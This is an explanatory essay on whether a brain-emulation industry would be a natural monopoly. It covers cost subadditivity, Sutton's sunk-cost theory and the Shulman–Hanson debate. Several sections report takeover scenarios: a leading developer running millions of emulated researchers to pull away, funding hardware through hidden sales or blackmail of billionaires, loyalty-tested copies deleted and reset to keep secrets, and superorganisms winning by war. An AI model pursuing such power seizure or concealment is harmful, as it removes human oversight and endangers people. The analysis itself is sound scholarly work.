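# Would brain emulation become a natural monopoly?

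## What an emulation industry would sell, and what a natural monopoly is

A brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists and futurists have argued since the 1990s about the industry that would follow if somebody did, because an em could do paid work and its owner could copy it like a file. One question is whether the industry would have room for more than one firm. This question goes back to the economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which uses an older word for ems, and to a series of blog posts from 2008. In those posts, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the first developer could pull away from its rivals, and Hanson argued that they would keep up.

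### What an emulation is and what it needs

In the standard technical account, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), researchers would scan a brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. The paper uses "simulation" for a model that mimics only a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also mimics their internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. An employer who wanted the writer's skills as well as her prose style would therefore need an emulation.

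*Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson 2012), a talk for a general audience, lists three technologies that an emulation requires: fast, highly parallel computers; scanners that capture brain tissue at fine spatial and chemical resolution; and, for every type of brain cell, a good enough model of how the cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and changes its internal state. With these, engineers would fit the scan to the cell models and connect the models in the same pattern as the original cells.

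That list doesn't include a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that a developer needs a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that update its state from moment to moment, but doesn't need to understand why the whole thing works. In 1994 Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who understands the language can do without understanding the program.

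Brain emulation is a small field and is far from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Laboratories have mapped the complete wiring of more than one adult fruit fly, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original map of a roundworm to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Clusters of graphics processors have run simulations close to the human brain in scale, though with much simplified cells. Lack of data limits emulation more than lack of computing power does. No method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, and nobody knows which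 biological details a faithful model can leave out.

If those problems were solved, the economics would depend on copying. A person needs two or three decades of growth and schooling before most kinds of productive work, and Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 to raise an American child to 18. A copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware it runs on. A firm could therefore train one worker and then make a million copies of her, as a software company writes a program once and ships it many times. Hanson wrote in 1994 that sellers of trained ems might charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover a large training bill, and that illicit copying might be a serious problem for them.

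Ems differ from ordinary software in that each additional working em needs its own computer, whereas an additional user of a word processor costs its publisher almost nothing. According to *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), an em's hardware cost is roughly proportional to its speed, so an em running at ten times human speed costs about ten times as much per clock hour and does about ten times the work. The sensible unit of sale is thus the em-hour, one hour of work at human speed.

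### The layers of the industry

Selling an em-hour takes a scan, software, hardware and a trained mind, and four different firms might own them.

Scanning is a service, and current methods for mapping every synapse destroy the brain. Technicians fix the tissue, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one. A scanning plant would be expensive, but an em economy might need few scans. Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages would fall to no more than about four times the cost of em hardware and utilities once firms had scanned 1,000 people able to compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. With so few scans to do, a second plant could stand idle much of the time.

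Most of the monopoly debate is about emulation software, the cell models and code that turn a scan into a running em. Nearly all of its cost comes from research and testing before the first sale, and much of its value would lie in knowing which biological details to omit. A developer could license it to anyone for next to nothing per copy, or refuse to license it.

The cost of hardware, by contrast, grows with every hour sold. Existing chip makers and data centres could in principle serve any em firm. But Hanson expects em hardware to be specialised to the task, so a supplier with a design that others lack could have an advantage.

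The trained minds could also become monopolies, though narrower ones. If one tax lawyer is better than all the others, copies of her could fill the whole market for tax law. Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em* that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", where a clan is all the copies of one original person. The profit would go to whoever controls the copying, which could be the clan, the investor who paid for the training, or the software developer. His 1994 article also suggested that the first few uploads might hold a strong advantage over latecomers, with more experience, lower costs and a proven record. That advantage would belong to the first people scanned, and the firm that wrote the software would share in it only if it owned those uploads or had a contract with them.

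### The test for natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole demand at lower total cost than any two or more firms. William Baumol, Elizabeth Bailey and Robert Willig gave the idea its modern form in 1977, in a definition that Noam quotes: an industry where "multifirm production is more costly than production by a monopoly". Economists call costs with this property subadditive. If C(q) is what it costs one firm to produce q units, the test for two firms is

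C(q1 + q2) < C(q1) + C(q2)

and for a natural monopoly the same must hold for every way of splitting the output, among any number of firms, at every level of output up to the whole of demand.

The simplest cost function that makes an industry a natural monopoly is C = F + cq, where F is a fixed cost and c is a constant running cost per unit. Splitting production between two firms leaves the total running cost unchanged but incurs F twice. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, uses this function as his basic case and adds that a natural monopoly's average cost need not keep falling as output grows. With C = 1 + q², average cost is lowest at q = 1 and rises after that, but one firm remains cheaper than two until output reaches √2, about 1.41.

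An illustration with invented numbers shows how little a pass can mean. Suppose that it costs $10 billion to develop emulation software, that an em-hour costs $1 in hardware and power, and that the world wants a trillion em-hours. One firm would spend $1.01 trillion, or $1.01 an hour. Two equal firms would each spend $510 billion on half a trillion hours, or $1.02 an hour. The industry is a natural monopoly by the formal test, and the second firm adds about 1 percent to total cost. The waste becomes serious only when demand is small beside the fixed cost:

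| Demand (em-hours) | Cost per hour, one firm | Two equal firms | Ten equal firms | Extra total cost of a second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $1.01 | $1.02 | $1.10 | about 1% |
| 100 billion | $1.10 | $1.20 | $2.00 | about 9% |
| 10 billion | $2.00 | $3.00 | $11.00 | 50% |

A saving of 1 percent is also easily lost. If a firm selling a trillion hours were slightly harder to manage than a firm half its size, so that its running cost rose above $1.01 an hour, two firms would be cheaper and the industry would no longer be a natural monopoly.

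The answer also depends on how the market is defined. If the market is only the software, and someone else pays for the hardware, almost all of the cost is fixed, so a second developer nearly doubles the cost of that layer. Emulation software could therefore be a strong natural monopoly even if em labour, which is what employers buy, were a very weak one. Writers who discuss "the emulation industry" seldom say which market they mean.

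### How many firms would survive

Subadditivity concerns efficiency, specifically how many firms could do the job most cheaply. Joskow distinguishes this from how many firms a market will end up with, and warns that subadditive costs alone do not show that a single firm will emerge.

Market size is one reason for the gap. Suppose buyers spend a total of S on em-hours whatever the price, and each firm sets its output taking its rivals' output as given, as in the textbook Cournot model. With N equal firms, each earns S/N² above its running costs. Firms keep entering until that margin just covers the fixed cost F, so N = √(S/F). If S is $1 trillion and F is $10 billion, N is 10. Ten firms could then break even, at a price of about $1.11 an hour, even though the market passes the test for natural monopoly.

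Even a lone supplier may have little power over prices if rivals can enter and leave the market without losing money. In the theory of contestable markets, which Baumol, John Panzar and Willig set out in 1982 and Joskow explains, the lone firm must price at average cost, because a rival could undercut any higher price and take all its customers. This result depends on having no sunk costs, meaning money that a firm cannot get back by leaving. But most spending on research into cell models is sunk. A rival would have to spend its $10 billion before knowing what price the incumbent would charge in reply, so it may reasonably stay out.

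The √(S/F) formula also assumes that F stays fixed as the market grows. If it does, a fourfold rise in spending doubles the number of firms, and a big enough market ends up with many. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) showed why this can fail. Technology sets some sunk costs, such as the price of a minimum-sized factory. Others, such as research and advertising, are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend. They spend more to win customers with a better product or a stronger brand. As the market grows, winning those customers is worth more, so every firm that intends to stay raises its budget, and fixed costs rise with market size. As a rough illustration (Sutton's own models are richer), if rivalry drives each firm's budget to a tenth of the market's total sales, the formula gives about three firms whether the market is worth a billion dollars or a trillion.

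The pattern has held up fairly well in ordinary industries. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) found support for most of his predictions. The lowest observed levels of concentration were higher where sunk costs were endogenous, and they fell more slowly as markets grew. *Does Sutton Apply to Supermarkets?* (Ellickson) divided nearly the whole United States into 51 supermarket regions and found that minimum concentration stayed above zero as markets grew. Ellickson attributed this to chains' investment in distribution systems that let them stock more variety. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Román, 2010) found that supermarket concentration in Chile did not vary with market size, while concentration fell with market size in trades less likely to have endogenous sunk costs.

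The same escalation seems possible in emulation, since a developer who made ems a few percent cheaper to run could offer a lower price to every employer in the world. How far it goes depends on the return to research. Vahaly, reviewing Sutton's 1998 book on technology, describes a parameter, alpha, comparing an entrant's profitability with existing firms' spending on research and development. If an entrant can earn little by outspending the incumbents, research budgets stay modest and the market has room for more firms.

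Sutton's theory gives the monopoly side only limited support, for two reasons. First, it predicts a minimum level of concentration, which Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, points out may be quite low. Three large firms would satisfy it, even if a different three replaced them every decade. Second, a developer's knowledge can leak to its rivals. Senyuta and Zigic, in *Managing Spillovers*, added these research spillovers to Sutton's framework and found that the minimum falls as spillovers grow, and reaches zero when they are large enough. A big research budget therefore limits the number of emulation firms only if developers keep most of their results from rivals.

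### Three claims that the debate runs together

People who say that emulation would "become a monopoly" may be making any of three claims.

In the strict sense, a market is a natural monopoly if costs are subadditive, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. That firm might be the pioneer or a later entrant with better software, and the market could remain a natural monopoly even if a new firm took it over every few years.

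Another is lasting dominance, in which the first developer keeps most of the market through many generations of the product. This doesn't require subadditivity. A pioneer could hold on through secrecy, a patent or control of some scarce input, or by improving faster than anyone else. William Sharkey's chapter *Natural monopoly and subadditivity of costs* (1982) does not count monopolies based on patents or essential inputs as natural, and describes them as generally transitory. Whether dominance in emulation would be transitory is disputed. Those who expect it to last think that ems working on better ems would renew the pioneer's lead faster than it wore away.

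The last claim is that the first developer could take over the world. Sotala describes an equivalent idea for artificial general intelligence, called a "hard takeoff", in which a system gains advantages so quickly that it becomes a dominant power before people can react. A developer's market share is a poor guide to whether it could take over. Railways, water companies and electricity grids have been treated as natural monopolies for generations, and governments have responded by regulating their prices. Conversely, a developer with a lead of some months and a large number of copies might try to seize power even in a market that would have supported ten firms a year later.

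## The case that the first developer would pull away

Carl Shulman set out the case for a runaway leader in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a blog post of 22 November 2008. It was a reply to Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, published the same day ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in machine intelligence). Hanson expected the leading project to work on making its ems cheaper and start selling them once they cost well below skilled wages, with rivals close behind throughout. Shulman accepted that ems would become cheap in roughly this way, but disagreed about what the leader would do next.

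### From thousands of engineers to millions

Shulman supposes that a billion-dollar emulation project might employ thousands of scientists and engineers, of widely varying quality, who learn the details of its design as they go. People like that are scarce, which limits how fast the software improves.

Once an em costs less to run than a skilled worker earns, hardware replaces expertise as the limit on the project's progress. The project can scan its own engineers and run copies of them for less than it would pay outsiders. (Hanson disputes that the copies are cheaper, since the project could have rented them out.) It can also run one em at high speed until she has mastered an unfamiliar field, and then copy her.

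Shulman adds that a few thousand people must have been making good progress until this point, because that is how the project lowered its costs. A much larger workforce of higher average quality should therefore be able to make much more progress, even with diminishing returns.

Suppose the first affordable em took 2,000 people ten years to produce, or 20,000 researcher-years. Two million ems running at human speed could do that much work in under four days. At first this would save time but not money, because if an em costs about as much as an engineer, 20,000 em-years would cost about as much as the original programme.

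### Shulman's growth model

Shulman describes the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that anyone has spent on improving the emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency level, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore has h·e researchers at work, and knowledge grows at the rate

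ds/dt = h·e(s)

Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run and doesn't specify e(s). A simple choice is e = k·s^b, where k is a constant and b measures how well research pays. Doubling the stock of knowledge multiplies efficiency by 2^b. Growth then takes one of three forms, where s0 is the starting stock:

- If b is below 1, growth is slower than exponential and each doubling takes longer than the last. At b = 1/2, for example, efficiency rises in a straight line.
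- If b equals 1, growth is exponential, with s = s0·exp(hkt).
- If b is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the solution becomes infinite at t* = s0^(1−b)/[(b−1)hk].

No real quantity becomes infinite, so in the last case something outside the equation must slow the process down by t*.

In the labour example, the stock doubles from 20,000 to 40,000 researcher-years in the first four days. The next doubling requires another 40,000. If the ems' efficiency improves only at the end of each doubling, this second one takes about five days at b = 1/2, just under four at b = 1, and two and a half at b = 1.5.

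Economists who study AI research have arrived at the same three cases. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much faster new discoveries come when existing technology improves by 1 percent. If discoveries speed up by less than 1 percent, growth fizzles out. If they speed up by more than that, growth accelerates without more people or computers.

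Hardware affects only the speed. With h fixed, a project with ten times as much hardware passes through the same levels of knowledge in the same order, in a tenth of the time, so b alone determines which kind of growth occurs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev 2026) reaches the same result with a more complex model, in which more computing, money or staff can speed up progress without turning a fading process into a self-amplifying one.

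In Shulman's equation, more hardware (a higher h) speeds up growth but doesn't change the kind of growth, though his wording suggests otherwise. He wrote that for steady doubling "we will need a different function for each possible value of h", and that ten times as much hardware would produce "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". This is correct if he meant doubling at a particular pace, since k would have to fall as h rose to keep the pace the same. But if software was doubling every year, ten times the hardware would make it double every five weeks, which onlookers might well call an explosion but is still exponential growth. A project with b below 1 would still slow down, only sooner. For h to have a true threshold, some opposing process would have to run on calendar time, such as knowledge going out of date at a fixed yearly rate, and Shulman's equation has no term for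 this.

### What happens to a lead

Suppose two developers have the same hardware and the same b, nothing leaks between them, and the second starts a time L after the first. The second then follows the same path as the first, delayed by L. If b is below 1, the ratio of the first developer's efficiency to the second's tends to 1. If b equals 1, the ratio stays at exp(hkL). If b is above 1, the ratio grows without limit as the first developer approaches t*.

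The table below gives the ratio for a six-month lead when each developer starts with 20,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 20,000 ems.

| Months since the leader started | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (follower starts) | 1.25 | 1.65 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.65 | 3.4 |
| 18 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 8 |
| 23 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 343 |

Between equally equipped developers, the leader pulls away only if b is above 1. At b = 1 it keeps a 65 percent advantage, which could be enough to hold a market if customers care mostly about price.

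The early gap is much larger if both developers have more hardware. If each could run two million ems at the start, then at b = 0.5 the leader would be 26 times as efficient as the follower on the day the follower started. The leader would be about twice as efficient six months later, and about 10 percent more efficient after five years. The early gap matters more for the risk of a seizure of power than for the structure of the industry ten years later.

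If the leader has more hardware than the follower, its lead can last even when b is below 1. With h1 units of hardware against the follower's h2, the efficiency ratio tends to (h1/h2)^(b/(1−b)) rather than 1. At b = 0.5, a leader that keeps ten times the follower's hardware ends up permanently ten times as efficient. At b = 1, its advantage grows exponentially. A developer could therefore turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using it to get hardware that rivals cannot match, even where returns to research are too low for the lead to last by itself.

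### How well research would pay

Nobody can measure b for emulation software, because no emulation exists yet. The nearest evidence comes from AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) estimates how many times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, which corresponds to b. It divides the yearly growth in efficiency on fixed tasks (0.92 in logarithmic units) by the yearly growth in research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which is wide enough to include all three kinds of growth. Other central estimates in the paper include 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models.

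A second condition for runaway growth in Tadepalli's model is that AI must take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough. Ems would largely meet this condition from the start, since an em of an engineer can by definition do the engineer's desk work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback in AI research would sustain itself if one more point on a standard index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual figure since coding agents arrived is roughly 9 percent and has been rising. Today's AI systems do only part of a researcher's job, so the feedback would probably be stronger for an em developer.

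For emulation specifically, b might start high and then fall because the first working em would probably model far more biology than it needed to. Hanson expects developers to find several orders of magnitude of savings easily by cutting corners, and further savings to be hard to find. In a comment on Hanson's post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could save that much without understanding how the emulated mind works. Hanson replied that he was measuring the savings relative to an overly detailed first model.

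If Hanson is right, how far the first developer pulls away depends largely on how many easy savings remain when ems first become cheaper than engineers. A project whose first em cost a thousand times an engineer's wage would have used up a thousandfold saving just to reach that point. The leader would then make the remaining savings, and its rivals would find the same ones later. Burtsev shows that a self-amplifying process can end like this once the remaining improvements become hard enough.

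Discussing computer chips in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, however, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that it would be an odd coincidence if progress became much harder at exactly the moment when machines took over the research. Progress might well become harder later, but until then the faster researchers would collect whatever gains there were. This supports Shulman's view that progress would not stop at the threshold, but it leaves open how far progress would go afterwards, and the size of a lasting lead depends on that.

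### Numbers, speed and experiments

Shulman's equation counts researcher-years and ignores how they are arranged. Two million people working for four days would not really do what 2,000 people do in ten years, because they would duplicate one another's work and couldn't wait for one another's results. Yudkowsky is scathing about how human science scales. In his judgement real progress has run at a roughly constant pace for decades while the number of scientists has grown enormously. He also cites a 1999 online chess game in which more than fifty thousand people took part against Garry Kasparov, with about five thousand voting on a typical move. They played far better than their strongest members could have done alone, and still lost. (Kasparov could read their discussion forum, which Yudkowsky concedes weakens the example.)

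The more researchers duplicate each other's work, the higher b must be for growth to accelerate. If doubling the workforce raised the pace of discovery by only 41 percent, b would have to exceed 2. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 already accounts for the duplication that came with past growth in AI staff, but not for the duplication that a sudden thousandfold expansion would cause.

An em developer could reduce the problem by copying trained ems and by running fewer ems faster. Yudkowsky blames much of the poor scaling on human limits, since people communicate slowly through speech and each person has to learn a skill afresh. Ems would still talk to one another, but copies of a trained em would already have its skills. A developer with hardware for two million ems at human speed could also choose to run about 2,000 of them a thousand times faster. That team would be the same size as the original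 one and would do ten years of work in under four days, with time for each discovery to build on the last. Yudkowsky thinks having this time matters more than having more researchers, and points out that Intel doesn't double its research staff to get new chips twice as fast.

Fast researchers still have to wait for experiments. To an em running at a thousand times human speed, a one-day test feels like nearly three years. Yudkowsky says faster thinkers would mostly be more frustrated in astronomy and high-energy physics, where researchers schedule every minute of instrument time. But most laboratories shut down at night so the staff can sleep, and he infers that in most fields the bottleneck is the researchers rather than the instruments.

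Much of the testing in emulation research would happen on computers. To find out whether a shortcut drove an em mad, a developer could run the altered em at a thousand times human speed, completing a subjective year in about nine hours. Questions about real neurons would still need tissue and microscopes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a model in which research effort depends on thinking and physical inputs, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending. If emulation research worked like that and the physical inputs stayed fixed, b would have to be above 1.43 for growth to accelerate. The paper also allows that technological progress might lag a few years behind increases in research effort, and that lag could be longer than the leader's entire head start.

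A delay also limits how fast an early gain can grow, and better hardware cannot remove that limit. Burtsev finds that when each improvement takes a full development cycle to feed back into research, the effect of an early gain can grow by no more than a fixed factor per cycle, however fast the research goes. If that factor were 1.5 and a cycle took three months, an early gain could grow at most about fivefold in a year. The leader would pull further ahead of a rival a year behind, but it couldn't win within a week.

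### Getting the hardware

Emulated researchers and their tests would compete for the same computers, so a developer with a fixed stock of hardware might not be able to keep accelerating. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far AI developers can substitute research labour for computing. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so more researchers could make up for scarce computers. When the model accounts for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two become strong complements, and adding researchers achieves little without more computing.

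Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest a way around the limit of fixed hardware, since better algorithms have also reduced the computing power that AI experiments need. The effect should be more direct in emulation. Many of the tests would consist of running an em, so software that halved the computing power an em needs would do the same for those tests. Fixed hardware therefore looks like a weaker objection to Shulman's argument than to similar arguments about AI.

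Even so, the leader needs a great deal of hardware to begin with. At an invented price of $100,000 per em per year, two million ems would cost $200 billion a year, although four days of them would cost only about $2 billion. Shulman suggests three sources:

- **Online sales.** Fast ems could produce music, games and books, which the project would sell through an existing company without revealing who made them. Customers would never get hold of the emulation software, and the project would spend the profit on research.
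- **Private backers.** The project could approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms, and prove its claim by having a fast em write a complex original text on request. It might persuade them, promise them vast rewards, or blackmail them.
- **A government.** A state backing the project could simply hand over a large part of the country's computing capacity.

The economist James Miller adds in *Billion Dollar Bots* that a project needs to rent computers only while it is using them. He roughly estimates that $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand off-peak hours.

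Secret online sales look too small to support millions of ems. A business that could do so would be among the largest in the world, and people would ask who was writing the books it sold. Private backers could more easily pay for a short burst of research, if there were enough suitable computers to rent. There might be few to spare if em hardware is as specialised as Hanson expects. Better chips would eventually add to the supply, but Yudkowsky expects chip factories to take too long to build for this to matter much in a rapid takeoff.

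Rivals could look for hardware too. Miller argued in reply to Shulman that a second firm with good long-term prospects could raise all the money it wanted, so larger profits would give the leader no financial advantage. Shulman answered that this assumes secure contracts. Lenders won't finance a firm that a government may seize, and a borrower that became powerful enough could refuse to repay. Where property is safe, Miller seems right, and the leader would then have a large hardware advantage only if it could buy or reserve computers before rivals understood why they needed them.

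### Whether the leader would sell

Selling ems would raise money for hardware but could reveal the design. Shulman argues that even a firm interested only in profit should wait before selling, because it cannot rely on patents or copyright to protect the design. A sale could therefore end its sole control, and competition would then drive down prices in markets it might have had to itself. If the firm kept the technology private while improving it, what it eventually sold would be worth much more. Yudkowsky added that many information companies already keep their source code private and sell a service. An em developer could likewise sell em-hours from its own data centres.

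Hanson thought the revenue from early sales would be irresistible even if selling led to more leaks. He also expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept ems, which gives a firm a reason to start early.

The growth model helps to decide between them. If the leader could make its ems a hundred times cheaper in a month, withholding them would cost it a month's revenue, and it would have a far better product before any rival appeared. If the same improvement took five years, the firm would lose five years of revenue, and rivals would probably arrive before then. A profit-seeking firm therefore has good reason to withhold ems only when self-improvement is fast. Withholding could enlarge a lead that fast self-improvement had already created, but it is unlikely to create one.

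### Whether governments would seize the technology

Shulman doesn't expect a private firm to get the chance to carry out this plan openly. He predicts that a government which learned of a low-cost emulation method would take it over under national security law and use its own computers to improve it. His reasons, mostly given in the comments on Hanson's post, are that ems would push wages below what a human needs to live on and upset the military balance. They would also soon outnumber biological people, so a democracy would have to either deny them the vote or hand over power. Shulman very much doubts that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the firm alone, and thinks this less likely than governments letting private citizens own nuclear missiles.

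Miller expected governments to act even earlier. He thought they would spend trillions on their own crash programmes once it was obvious that cheap ems were coming. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer to go slowly and safely, but each would be better off racing, regardless of what the other did.

Hanson replied that emulation is not intrinsically more winner-take-all, or more disruptive of the geopolitical order, than "most any tech that displaces competitors via lower costs". He argued that nuclear weapons are good only for war, whereas firms and countries would adopt ems because they profited from them. He accused Shulman and Miller of assuming that everyone would behave as if in a total war, which can cause such a war. Shulman denied thinking peace was impossible. He said that dealing with an unstable arms race over such a technology required either treaties backed by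 inspection or trust in the leading developer's motives, and that he preferred treaties.

Hanson's comparison is persuasive if returns to research are modest and hardware is widely available, because a rival can then recover from a late start, as it can with most cheaper production methods. The comparison is weaker if b is above 1 or if the leader can keep rivals from getting hardware, since few cost-cutting technologies also supply the research staff for their next version. But governments would have to decide how to respond before anyone knew which conditions held. A president who believed Shulman might seize the technology even if Hanson was right. That would end the private firm's lead, but the world might still have more than one supplier, since other governments could seize or build projects of their own.

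## The case that loyal copies would keep secrets and act as one

The leads calculated above assume that nothing leaks from the first developer to its rivals. Shulman thought an em developer could prevent nearly all leaks by choosing its staff well. In his 2008 comments, he supposed that the first developer would scan clever people who shared an ideology and copy them until it had millions of workers with the same aims. Copying one person, he wrote, would be an easy way to build "cartels with an utterly unprecedented combination of cohesion and scale".

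He used the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, as an example of why aims matter. He said the project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, while counterintelligence against the Nazis was more successful.

### How copies could stay loyal

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a superorganism as a group of related ems who will each sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Its owner starts from a saved state, a stored file of an em at one moment, including her motives and loyalties. The owner runs copies from this file through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects their software directly. If they pass, every later copy from the same file starts work with the same tested motives.

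Experience would gradually change those motives, so the owner deletes each copy after a limited time, such as a day, and starts a fresh one from the file.

The copies have to accept deletion, and Shulman thinks that suitable people already exist. Some agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological connection or continuity, which a copy might provide. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But he points out that the question was about a successor, while a deleted em would often leave behind only sibling copies. Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier accepts death. Even an em who cared only about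 her own future copies would want them to care about one another, since she would care about each of them equally.

### What the owner would gain

One gain comes from reusing a worker's best moments. People work much less well when tired, distracted or bored. An owner could save an em at her sharpest, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when she finished. For a longer job, the owner would save a new state once the em had learned the background, and copies of that state would do the separate parts. Shulman guesses that this could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

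Gains from training could compound. The owner could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, use the best performers as templates for the next round, and delete the rest to free their computers. It could also test software changes that mimic drugs or surgery, although Shulman expects most of these to leave the em impaired or mentally ill. Some methods would work only on the person they were developed with. Shulman thinks superorganisms would gain most from these methods, and a rival who learned of one could do little with it without a scan of the same person.

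### Profit without patents

Competition would make it difficult for an owner to profit from an em she has improved. Suppose an em's work sells for $50 an hour and the computer it runs on rents for $1 an hour. Anyone who has a copy of the em gains $49 an hour by running another. Owners therefore keep making copies, which pushes wages down and computer rents up until the two meet. Shulman compares the result to a cross between today's software markets and Malthusian population growth, in which numbers rise until incomes barely cover subsistence.

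Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training costs $1 million and is spread over a million copies, it adds only a dollar to the lifetime cost of each.

The formula needs at least two competing ems. If one owner controlled all the ems fit for a job, it could run fewer of them and keep the wage high. Hanson states this condition in *The Age of Em*, attributing the fall in wages to "competitively supplied ems" in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib. His forecast of subsistence wages therefore assumes that nobody has a monopoly, and can't be used as evidence that nobody would get one.

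Suppose, to take invented numbers, that ordinary ems sell an hour of work for $1, which is what their hardware costs. A developer spends $5 billion to find a training method that lets an em do 25 percent more work on the same hardware, which cuts the cost of an ordinary em's hour of work to 80 cents. If the developer sells 100 billion of these hours a year at just under $1, it makes nearly $20 billion a year. If copies of the improved em spread freely, the price falls to 80 cents and the developer never recovers its $5 billion.

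Software companies use patents and copyright to prevent unauthorised copying. Shulman doubts that either would work for ems, partly because em labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any program is today, making piracy far more profitable. A superorganism could do without the courts because its members wouldn't want to make unauthorised copies.

The copies would have to be extremely reliable, since one stolen or disloyal copy could be copied again without limit. If each of a million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of defecting in a given year, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one would defect. In practice the chances would not be independent, because fresh copies of the same brain state would tend to react alike. Thorough tests on some copies would therefore reveal a lot about the rest. But if the tests missed a situation in which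 they would defect, a great many might defect at once.

Loyal ems also couldn't protect everything the developer knew. Anyone who stole the emulation software could use it to run scans of other people. The thousands of human engineers who built the first affordable em would know how it worked, and the developer couldn't reset them to a saved state. Loyal ems could best protect the improvements they made later.

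### From superorganisms to a single firm

When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a group of copies that is even slightly more productive can outbid the others for computers. The others can no longer afford to run. Shulman concludes that superorganisms "of one sort or another" could easily come to dominate an unregulated market.

Shulman predicts what kind of supplier would survive, but not how many. Two developers could each build a superorganism from a different person, and each superorganism could be better at different work. He also assumes a competitive market in which several groups of copies bid for the same hardware. A developer with the only emulation software wouldn't face that pressure. Shulman calls the paper a very brief sketch, and he doesn't estimate what the testing and resetting would cost.

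He also expects that several superorganisms might coexist and sign treaties. Two countries that distrusted each other could each run their government with copies from a different superorganism. Joint teams of copies would inspect each country. The governments would let the inspectors send only short, public messages, and would regularly return the inspectors to their saved states so that they couldn't carry military secrets home.

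Extending such treaties could eventually produce a "singleton", Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level. Bostrom explains in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) that a singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does, so a world with one could still have ten emulation firms.

War is a more direct way to get a single winner. A superorganism might attack even if retaliation would destroy 90 percent of its members, because it could build more hardware and replace them with copies. The winner could allow only one supplier of ems, but a monopoly that rested on military force wouldn't be a natural one.

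### Whether the people scanned would be loyal

In 2008, Hanson raised three objections to Shulman's cartels. First, a project that wanted profit would scan people who were likely to stay sane as ems and earn high wages, and such people are unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". Second, twins fight, and ideologues split into factions. Third, learning how to modify human nature substantially would take some time.

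Shulman replied to the first that loyalty is profitable, so a chief executive who understood the value of a cartel might scan close friends and relatives and test whether their friendship survived scanning. Caplan also disagreed with Hanson about who would be copied, asking on Econlib in 2016 why most ems wouldn't be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics content to serve their employers. Such workers might keep an employer's secrets, but they might be just as willing to work for someone who stole a copy of them.

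Shulman answered the objections about twins and ideologues by saying that the copies would know what competition would do to them if their cartel broke up. They could settle disputes by something like a vote and force the losers to comply. Adult twins have had decades of separate experience, so they are a poor comparison for copies that separated an hour ago. Twins are a better comparison for copies working as managers and researchers, who have to run for months to be useful. The developer wouldn't have to modify human nature, because Shulman's method relies on choosing and resetting people.

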